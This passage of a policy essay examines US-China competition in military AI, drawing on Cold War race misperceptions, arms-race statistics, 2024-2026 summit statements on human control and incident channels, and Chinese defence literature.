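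That is a serious problem for the view that exaggerated fear drove the whole Cold War race. But it does not show that American weapons had no effect on Soviet plans, since Moscow could have been reacting to the missiles without Washington seeing it. In his draft memorandum to President Johnson on the 1968 budget, McNamara kept the number of Minuteman missiles at 1,000 but proposed giving 400 of them multiple warheads, so a steady number of missiles did not mean the United States had stopped competing.

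### The German bomb

American and British scientists had better reason to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany was soon at war with much of Europe. Haydn Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* that the scientists were still mistaken, because Germany decided in 1942 against a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb.

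By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project because he had joined only to forestall a German bomb. He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. The others continued, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

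Fear of Germany was therefore important in starting the project but not needed to finish it. The continuing war with Japan gave the government another reason to go on, so the case is not a clean test of what happens when a race turns out to be imaginary. The mistake also does not show that starting was unreasonable, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of one could justify a large programme.

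Belfield warns against assuming that one is in a race, citing the German bomb and the missile gap. Belfield chose these cases because the belief in a race was false, so they cannot show how often such beliefs are false. Governments can also miss a real competitor. Kaplan describes a US naval intelligence chief who refused for years to accept that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, because he could not believe another country had the know-how.

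### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have compared large numbers of disputes to find out whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers. He measured arms races by multiplying the growth rates of the two countries' military spending, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

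Critics objected to both Wallace's index and his choice of disputes. A world war, for example, can enter the data as many separate pairs of countries, so one event is counted several times. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, repeated the test with other researchers' measures and sets of disputes. The link between arming and war remained positive and statistically significant, and removing the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the arms races earlier researchers had counted as peaceful were followed by war between the two countries within five years. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often disputes without an arms race also led to war within five years.

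Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. An invented example shows how it could be spurious. Suppose 30 of 100 disputes are bitter and 70 are mild. Whether or not the countries arm, 80 per cent of the bitter disputes end in war and none of the mild ones do. If the countries arm in 25 of the bitter disputes and 5 of the mild ones, 20 of the 30 disputes with an arms race end in war (67 per cent), compared with 4 of the 70 without one (6 per cent). These figures resemble Wallace's, although arming has no effect in the example.

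One realistic worry is that arms races and wars share causes. Toby Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* found that countries are most likely to race when they are competing over something important to them, which is also when one would expect them to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl wanted tests that accounted for other causes of war and included minor powers. Sample, who called their comments generally well reasoned, examined several causes together in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) and extended her work to minor states in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002).

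*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified another flaw in studies that look only at disputes. Such studies leave out every arms race that deterred a dispute, so they cannot show whether arming prevents conflict. The paper started from long-standing rivalries instead and still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This approach deals with the missing cases better than it deals with the possibility that hostility causes both the arming and the war. Some rivalries are more bitter than others, and countries may arm when they expect a war.

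Even if arms races cause wars, a particular country was not necessarily wrong to arm. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If it is, the danger comes from those circumstances, and holding back could be worse. The statistics are also weak evidence about two nuclear powers, because most of the great-power wars in such data took place before 1945, and the largest nuclear arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

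### Where the comparison with AI fails

Missiles need launch sites, and once satellites could photograph the likely areas, the United States settled the argument over the missile gap in about a year. Satellites reveal much less about software, so a mistaken belief about Chinese military AI could last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Civilian AI is easier to judge than Soviet missiles were, because companies sell or publish their models and anyone can test them. But these tests reveal little about how well an army could use the models in a war.

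Wallace's index would also miss private investment in AI, and companies' motives are hard to identify. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, notes that motives determine whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race, and that researchers struggle to observe them. If Alibaba and Alphabet both spend more on computing power, they may be responding to each other, to domestic competitors or to customers.

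In an essay reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races in the quality of weapons lead to war less often than races in their number. Competition in AI is mainly about quality, so his argument may be a reason for some optimism. But he was writing about weapons whose improvements a rival could eventually see, and rivals often can't see improvements in AI.

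### Mistaken beliefs and race language

These cases show that a government can badly misjudge a rival and spend heavily as a result, and that the spending can continue after the mistake is corrected. They provide much less evidence about the effects of language. The CIA's history of the missile gap concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blamed the impression made by Soviet successes, and public comparisons between what Moscow might build and what Washington planned to. The intelligence agencies had not made those comparisons. Politicians and journalists presented an uncertain forecast as a contest that the United States was losing, which is close to what critics of race framing describe today.

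But the forecast was also wrong, and Americans heard it together with the talk of a missile gap. An accurate forecast of four launchers would have given that talk very little support. Eisenhower and Kennedy are the closest example of leaders who had similar information and described it differently. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the story that Kennedy was kept uninformed until he became president. But according to Kaplan, nobody in Congress knew about the U-2, whose photographs had helped convince Eisenhower that the gap was doubtful. So the two men differed in what they knew as well as in what they said.

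## What US-China talks show about how each side sees the other's control

Satellite photographs settled the dispute over the missile gap, but they cannot show whether commanders control their software. American and Chinese officials therefore depend heavily on what the other side says about its military AI in official papers, at summits and in unofficial meetings. A government would promise human control of its weapons whether or not it had it, so the promise is weak evidence of control. The statements are better evidence of what each side distrusts in the other, and of how much the two will agree to while they compete.

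### Distrust of motives

In the months before April 2022, the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk spoke a handful of times with retired Chinese military leaders about the risks of AI. He writes in CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) that they saw the Pentagon's ethical principles and its talk of "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way to avoid multilateral negotiations on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations, because it defined the weapons it wanted to ban so narrowly.

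Both complaints are about US sincerity. According to Fedasiuk, the officers objected that Washington was avoiding restrictions, not that it might lose control of its weapons. This distrust still matters for stability, because more principles will not reassure someone who thinks the existing ones are a pretext. But the evidence is thin, since it consists of one American's account of a few conversations with officers who no longer held commands.

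Hegseth's January 2026 strategy later gave the officers some support by dismissing the department's earlier approach to responsible AI as "Utopian Idealism". They could take this as proof that the department had never meant its principles, though it may have meant them under one administration and dropped them under the next.

American assessments of the PLA are often about politics too. Larry Wortzel's article in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024) describes the PLA as struggling to balance political control and technological progress. Political control means the party's control over its officers. This is different from the officers' control over their software, and an army could have much of one and little of the other.

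CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* comes closer to the fear that deterrence theory describes, with a scenario in which China starts a war by launching a strike it wrongly believes is a counterattack. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended that the Pentagon discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with the Chinese military, but the CSIS article is subtitled "China's Military Does Not Want to Talk". However, Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had written about the need for such a dialogue in The New York Times in 2020.

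### What China would ban

In July 2022, three months after Fedasiuk's article, China (2022) submitted a working paper to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries a large enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
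- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China suggested a treaty, modelled on the international ban on blinding lasers, to prohibit weapons with all five characteristics. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A designer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch or by preventing the weapon from learning in the field. The Americans' scepticism about the ban was therefore reasonable.

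Acceptable weapons must meet a much stricter standard. They must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. But China wanted each country to decide how to meet this standard.

Some weapons fit neither category. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operators and keeps attacking radar stations, as programmed. It falls outside the "unacceptable" category because it chooses its targets and does not learn, and outside the "acceptable" one because nobody can suspend it. Yet weapons that nobody can recall are among the most dangerous in a crisis.

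The proposal also focuses more on humanitarian harm than on stability. China argued that a reconnaissance drone, however autonomous, raises no humanitarian concern because it does not kill anyone. That is true, but an American drone that found China's mobile missile launchers could alarm Beijing more than one carrying a bomb.

A country could choose a narrow definition for reasons other than bad faith. China warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defences, and the United States doesn't want a general prohibition either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot.

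### Which texts each side accepted

China had set out its general position in December 2021, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China called on countries to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people could suspend them at any time, and avoid using immature technology that might have serious consequences. It also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage", opposed using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, and wanted barriers to scientific exchange removed.

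The requests about advantage and barriers concern what a strong country might do with AI that works. Any country that was behind would have reason to make them, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing thinks the Pentagon can control its systems. China's position has changed little since then. In 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still cited the 2021 paper and advocated a "people-centered approach" to military AI.

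The United States offered its own text in February 2023, the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Governments have also negotiated texts at a series of international summits on military AI that began in The Hague that month.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
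| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led political declaration | February 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Leaders' statement on nuclear use, Lima | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China sent a delegation to A Coruña even though it declined to sign the declaration. The delegation's leader, an arms-control official from the Chinese foreign ministry, explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI there.

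A government that declines to endorse a text on human control may still accept human control. China declined the Seoul text in September 2024 but accepted human control over nuclear use two months later. The wording may partly explain the change. The Seoul text asked for human control over the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, while the later statement mentioned only the decision.

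### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi made that statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders agreed that both countries must keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had not made this statement before. In the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, he presented it as proof that they could manage risk "even with competition".

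Both accounts add that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. China had used that phrase in its 2021 paper, so the United States accepted some of China's wording. This is a small sign that the two governments negotiated the text rather than just exchanging slogans.

The statement mostly recorded existing practice. Fedasiuk had written in 2022 that nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, but that shipboard defences, which might well be involved in a naval confrontation, did not. The statement doesn't apply to those defences. It also doesn't apply to early warning, so a leader who retaliated in response to a false computer warning would still have kept human control over the decision.

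### Unofficial talks and the meaning of words

Experts can discuss such gaps more freely than officials can. In a Track II dialogue, people from two countries, often including former officials and military officers, meet unofficially, and nothing they say commits their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants had met for years but still needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries, because the two sides could mean different things by the same term. Commanders who have never met could therefore easily misread a promise of "human control".

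In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gives a broader explanation for the lack of progress. She agrees with an American colleague that the two countries have a special responsibility to govern military AI, but thinks strategic rivalry hinders genuine dialogue. She describes the situation as a security dilemma that both must escape. On this view, each side's mistrust comes from their relationship, and a technical demonstration of control would not remove it.

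The dialogue continued in September 2026, when Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The two governments were also discussing AI at the time, in their latest round of official talks, but mainly through the officials who handle trade.

### Three summits in 2026

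Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the meeting produced few major new deals. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They seem to have meant more than nuclear stability, since Chinese accounts of the relationship also cover trade, drugs and online fraud.

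AI became a main subject of the talks in September. On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

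Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House published its announcement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, and China published its list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table also includes the November summit in Shenzhen.

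| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human role (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military use |

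According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not use the term. Trump uses it for AI in general, but to many researchers it means AI far more capable than people. A Chinese official who took it in the researchers' sense could conclude that the channel didn't cover an ordinary targeting program.

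On 2 October, a week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was avoiding further cooperation. It also reported his voluntary accord with six American technology companies. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

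Bessent was more enthusiastic. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and does not describe a joint commitment on military AI. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence. Beijing may accept Bessent's description without having wanted to publish it, but for now the only evidence of the military understanding is his statement.

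It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The leaders' own conversation about AI could not replace one, because they would not have had time to compare testing methods or decide who should take calls.

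### What counts as a major military action

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during the interview, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first wording covers far more decisions than the other two. The table applies each wording literally to some invented situations.

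| Situation | 2024 nuclear statement | Humans involved in any decision | Humans involved in starting major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear strike | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A leader orders a nuclear strike because of a false computer warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software starts a missile campaign against air bases | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
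| A warship's defences fire at an aircraft on their own | Not covered | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Drones choose their own targets in an operation that a general has started | Not covered | Forbidden, unless the general's order is enough | Allowed |

The warship matters most here because deterrence theory predicts trouble when one side cannot tell whether an officer ordered a shot, even if the shot is small by military standards. In the war game that Lamparth and colleagues ran, an American defence system killed Chinese fishermen after the president had approved its use. A human was involved in that decision, so the accident would have been compatible with the narrower versions of the understanding.

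"Involved" is also weaker than "control", which includes the ability to stop a system. A junior officer with seven seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be involved, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that this officer might be a poor check on the machine. Xi's phrase, "under human control", sounds stricter, but he did not apply it to particular weapons. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

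### How useful an alert would be

Lonergan argues that people should judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret. The agreements do not restrain either country's AI development or change which of them is ahead, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. These limits would make an arms-control treaty nearly useless, but a hotline can help without verification as long as each side sometimes believes what the other tells it.

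The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow offers some encouragement. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Middle East war, the United States used it to explain why its aircraft were flying towards the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israel had just attacked. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

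A 1971 agreement more closely resembles the new channel. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, so officers on both sides knew roughly what they had to report. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which AI incidents would justify using the new channel. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

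The earlier warship example, with its invented numbers, shows how much an alert might achieve. A government that put the chance of a deliberate order at 10 per cent, and the chance of unordered fire at 5 per cent, raised the first figure to 69 per cent after a shot. Suppose the rival then uses the channel to call the shot an accident. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often the rival would tell the truth and how often it would lie:

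| The rival claims an accident after | Chance of an order if it claims an accident | Chance of an order if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of accidents and 50% of deliberate attacks | 55% | 92% |
| 90% of accidents and 10% of deliberate attacks | 20% | 95% |
| 30% of accidents and 10% of deliberate attacks | 43% | 74% |

A call over a trusted channel can therefore persuade one side that an apparent attack was probably an accident, but the lack of a call makes it seem more likely that the attack was ordered. This is a problem because Chinese officials often decline to use such channels in a crisis. Beijing cut several of them after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 (Bresnick, 2024, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*). Suppose American officials expect a call after 90 per cent of accidents, as in the table's middle row, but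 their Chinese counterparts would make one after only 30 per cent. If no call comes, the Americans will think there is a 95 per cent chance that the attack was ordered, when the right figure is 74 per cent. A hotline that one side ignores could therefore make a crisis worse than having no hotline.

Secrecy gives both sides another reason not to report incidents. The world would soon notice a nuclear explosion, so reporting one gives little away. But a government that reported a fault in its targeting software would reveal a weakness its rival might never have found. Governments will probably report visible incidents, such as a collision or a shot, more readily than near misses that would reveal how well they control their systems.

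Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. That sounds more like an escaped model or a cyberattack, so the channel may not be meant for weapons. The item most relevant to military control may be one that China listed separately in September, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Unlike Bessent and He, the people who signed it would command the ships and aircraft.

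### Agreement amid race talk

These agreements disprove the strong claim that race framing prevents cooperation on military AI. Biden's officials were preoccupied with beating China when he and Xi made the nuclear statement. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" less than two weeks before agreeing to the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but in the same interview he insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement. China uses competitive language too, and Lonergan quotes the call in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

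The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that race framing limits cooperation to steps that slow neither side down. Every measure so far has been of this kind. The nuclear statement matched what both countries already did, answering a hotline doesn't delay a model or a weapon, and exchanging testing methods might even save time. Trump cited American leadership when he explained why he did not want new guardrails.

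But the pattern doesn't show that the framing set the limit. Rivals usually agree first on measures that require few concessions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hotline. An official who never spoke of a race but knew that China was close behind might also have refused anything that slowed American companies. The competition may even have helped produce the agreements. Countries that don't expect to clash have little need for a channel, and Bessent justified this one by the need for more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

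These agreements do not change how much risk either country accepts at home. Hegseth's officials can still waive tests, and Chinese commanders have promised nothing about how they test their systems. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The clearest sign of progress would be a definition of "major military actions" that included automated defences at sea, because both navies would then have to decide when an officer must approve a shot.

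## Whether Chinese defence writing reflects China's relative position

The main public evidence on whether Chinese concerns about American military AI reflect China's relative position is what Chinese officers, engineers and academics write for one another, rather than the statements officials tailor to the other side in negotiations. This writing includes thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles on military AI, most of them only in Chinese.

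### What the claim predicts

Different explanations for the concern predict different worries. If it comes from China being behind, Chinese authors should worry most about the capabilities in which the United States leads, and should urge China to catch up. They should find little fault with China's own programmes, since those are how it would catch up. Their worry should also fade as the gap narrows.

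| Explanation | What authors should worry about | What should ease the worry |
|---|---|---|
| China is behind in military AI | American systems that China cannot match | Catching up |
| China has a smaller nuclear force | Anything that could find its missiles or stop them, with or without AI | More warheads, better hidden |
| China's own systems are unreliable | Poor data, weak testing, bad advice to commanders | Better engineering |
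| The Party insists on control | Machines or officers acting outside its authority | Proof of obedience |
| The technology is dangerous in anyone's hands | Speed, error and escalation on both sides | Restraint by both countries |

China's smaller nuclear force is also a matter of relative position, but in nuclear weapons rather than AI. China could catch up with the United States in AI and still have fewer submarines to lose.

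### The articles and how far to trust them

Much of the research comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) assessed what PLA officers, defence engineers and academics had written about AI and future weapons. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined the obstacles Chinese experts saw to the PLA's use of AI. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, read articles totalling more than 800,000 characters and used software to count the words. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, updated RAND's earlier work.

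| Study | Sample | Published | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 articles | 2016–2020 | Expert writing on AI and future weapons |
| Bresnick | 130 articles, 59 of them used closely | 2020–2022 | AI terms paired with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon" |
| Zeng | 140 articles | 1988–2022 | "Intelligent" and "military" both in the title |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles and news items | January 2024–July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus PLA media |

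A search for "strategic stability" will find authors who worry about it, while a search for "intelligent" and "military" will mostly find enthusiasts. The articles Bresnick found therefore probably exaggerate how anxious Chinese experts are, and those Zeng found probably exaggerate how eager they are.

Chinese defence experts also have reasons not to write exactly what they think. Bresnick argues that they are unlikely to mislead deliberately, because they write for other Chinese experts, but acknowledges that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations as signs of perceived weakness. If an engineer wrote that China should build better sensors, Bresnick took it as doubt about the existing ones. This is a sensible way to read censored writing, but experts everywhere recommend more work in their own field, so a recommendation may not reflect such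 doubt.

Funding may instead lead authors to exaggerate the American lead. Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation CNA, studied Chinese research on kill chains and found that almost half of the articles acknowledged government or military funding. An engineer who depends on such grants has a motive to describe the American lead as alarming, much as the US Air Force had a motive to believe in the missile gap.

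Some of the writing is propaganda. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI, one of the PLA's official social media accounts warned the United States against opening Pandora's box, although the PLA was pursuing military AI itself. Other passages may repeat American arguments. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a survey of Chinese views, lists the same three factors in nuclear risk as CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* and cites that paper for them. A warning in a Chinese journal may likewise have originated in Washington, in which case it is better evidence of what its author reads than of China's relative position.

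None of these authors sets policy, and many know nothing about classified programmes. Bresnick does not claim that they influence the PLA. Their articles are evidence of what Chinese specialists think is worth debating, but only indirect evidence of what Xi Jinping or his generals believe.

### Fear of American strengths

Chinese authors worry most about American strengths. Those CSET studied feared that American advances could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond to an attack. Their specific concerns included the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts also fear American surveillance that could locate China's launchers on land and at sea.

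The PLA's purchasing requests also fit this pattern, and spending is harder to fake than opinion. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In their judgement, the requests emphasised countering perceived American advantages, especially through technology to detect ships and submarines or to counteract satellites, but they did not count the requests by purpose. Most of the projects were small and many were due within three to six months, so the requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants to try than of what it has.

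These fears depend on where Chinese defence writers think China stands, which they may have wrong. CSET found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. CSET compared this to the missile gap. If an American official or company exaggerates a programme to appear to be winning, a Chinese analyst may believe it and conclude that China is further behind than it is. Relative position and race framing are therefore not entirely separate sources of concern.

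But a country with a smaller nuclear force would have many of the same fears. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, examined Chinese writings mostly from 2017 to 2022. They described China's relationship with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two arsenals are unequal but neither side can prevent the other from retaliating. In their view, this stability lasts only if the stronger side does not undermine the weaker side's ability to retaliate. Otherwise, the weaker side has to upgrade its forces, and an arms race follows.

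Most of these authors did not think China needed to match the American arsenal. They worried about missile defence, precise conventional weapons, and attacks through space and computer networks. AI could make all of these more effective, but China is exposed to them however good its own AI is, because it has a small force that it must be able to hide.

A hypothetical example shows why the United States and China would not be equally confident even if they had the same technology. According to Alex Lewis Richter's 2025 review of Chinese debates for the Jamestown Foundation, the United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines and China has six in operation. Suppose that five American and two Chinese submarines are at sea, that both countries use the same AI to search for them, and that finding one submarine does not help to find the next.

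| Chance of finding any one submarine | Chance that the US finds both Chinese submarines | Chance that China finds all five American submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |

In both rows China has more to fear than the United States, even though neither country is ahead in AI. Richter cites a Chinese scholar who said in 2024 that researchers were studying AI's effect on missile submarines because China had fewer and worse-performing ones than other nuclear powers.

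Not every Chinese author shares this fear. Richter also describes some who doubt that drones with conventional warheads could destroy reinforced silos, or that any country could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans. But the size and quality of China's nuclear forces explain the fear, where it exists, at least as well as a gap in AI does.

### Calls to catch up

The earliest article Zeng cites is from 1988. In it, Qian Xiaojiang noted that the United States was rapidly developing AI systems to support decisions and thought China should have "some sense of urgency" about studying them. Few people seem to have taken this up, and Chinese interest in military AI stayed low until 2015.

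It then grew quickly after a series of American events. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to keep America's military advantage. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. China's State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American reports.

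Zeng concludes that the United States is both a benchmark and a model for China. Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned it, and the articles named it more often than all other countries combined. In 2017 Wang Li, of the defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that China urgently needed to catch up because "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, thought China could catch up in machinery by updating its equipment, and in information technology over time, but that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

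Hu's argument is a Chinese example of race framing, and it closely resembles what American advocates of racing say about a decisive lead. But Zeng's timeline cannot establish whether American words or American achievements prompted it, because Chinese interest rose after both the Third Offset, a declaration of intent, and AlphaGo, a working program.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what Chinese authors want. Zeng finds that they focus on catching up rather than overtaking. Bresnick finds that they see AI as a unique chance to catch up with or surpass the United States. Liu Guozhi, a PLA lieutenant general, said in 2017 that China could "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver does on a bend. Both attitudes fit the claim about relative position, because both imply that China is behind.

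Calls to catch up are a weak test of the claim, though, because leaders of countries that are ahead also urge speed, as Hegseth did in his strategy. A few Chinese authors are more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could harm the PLA's modernisation. Zeng found little such caution elsewhere in the sample.

### Doubts about China's own systems

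Chinese authors criticise their own country's programmes. The experts whom Bresnick studied complained that the PLA keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war in more than 40 years, so it has little combat data with which to train AI, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some experts pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Others wanted common standards for testing, which they said China lacked.

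Some of these complaints are to be expected from a country that is behind. An engineer who thinks Chinese AI will perform badly in a war wants it to improve, and may point to the Americans as proof that it can. Much of what Wang and colleagues found is of this kind. PLA authors worried that AI would invent facts, create "information cocoons" that lead officers to overlook whatever the system has not shown them, or make errors so unlike human ones that nobody would think to check for them.

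Bresnick found that Chinese authors worried both that AI could cause a war and that China could lose one. Many had misgivings about using systems that people could not explain, predict or control, because these might start or escalate a conflict, or kill civilians and friendly troops. CSET's earlier study also found that many experts feared AI developments "in either country" could undermine strategic stability. Being behind the United States does not explain these fears about stability, because someone worried only about an American lead would welcome every Chinese advance. These authors thought some Chinese advances could make both countries less safe.

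Bresnick reports that, despite their concerns, the Chinese experts appeared to favour developing the new systems, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. China's relative position may therefore influence what they recommend more than what they fear. They see the danger on both sides but recommend accepting it because of the rival, as competitors do in several of the formal models.

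A weaker version of the prediction, that authors criticise their own side less, has some support. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, security experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes in the other's policies and technologies, but less sensitive to changes in their own. If so, China's relative position does not explain the habit, because experts in the leading country share it.

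There is little sign that the Party's insistence on control drives the concern. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles or reports specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the Chinese government had introduced rules for AI-generated content, including penalties for output that damages the PLA's image. The PLA may assume that its systems are loyal, or discuss the matter in private. In the articles that Bresnick read, writers who worried about controllability mostly meant human control of machines rather than the Party's control of the people.

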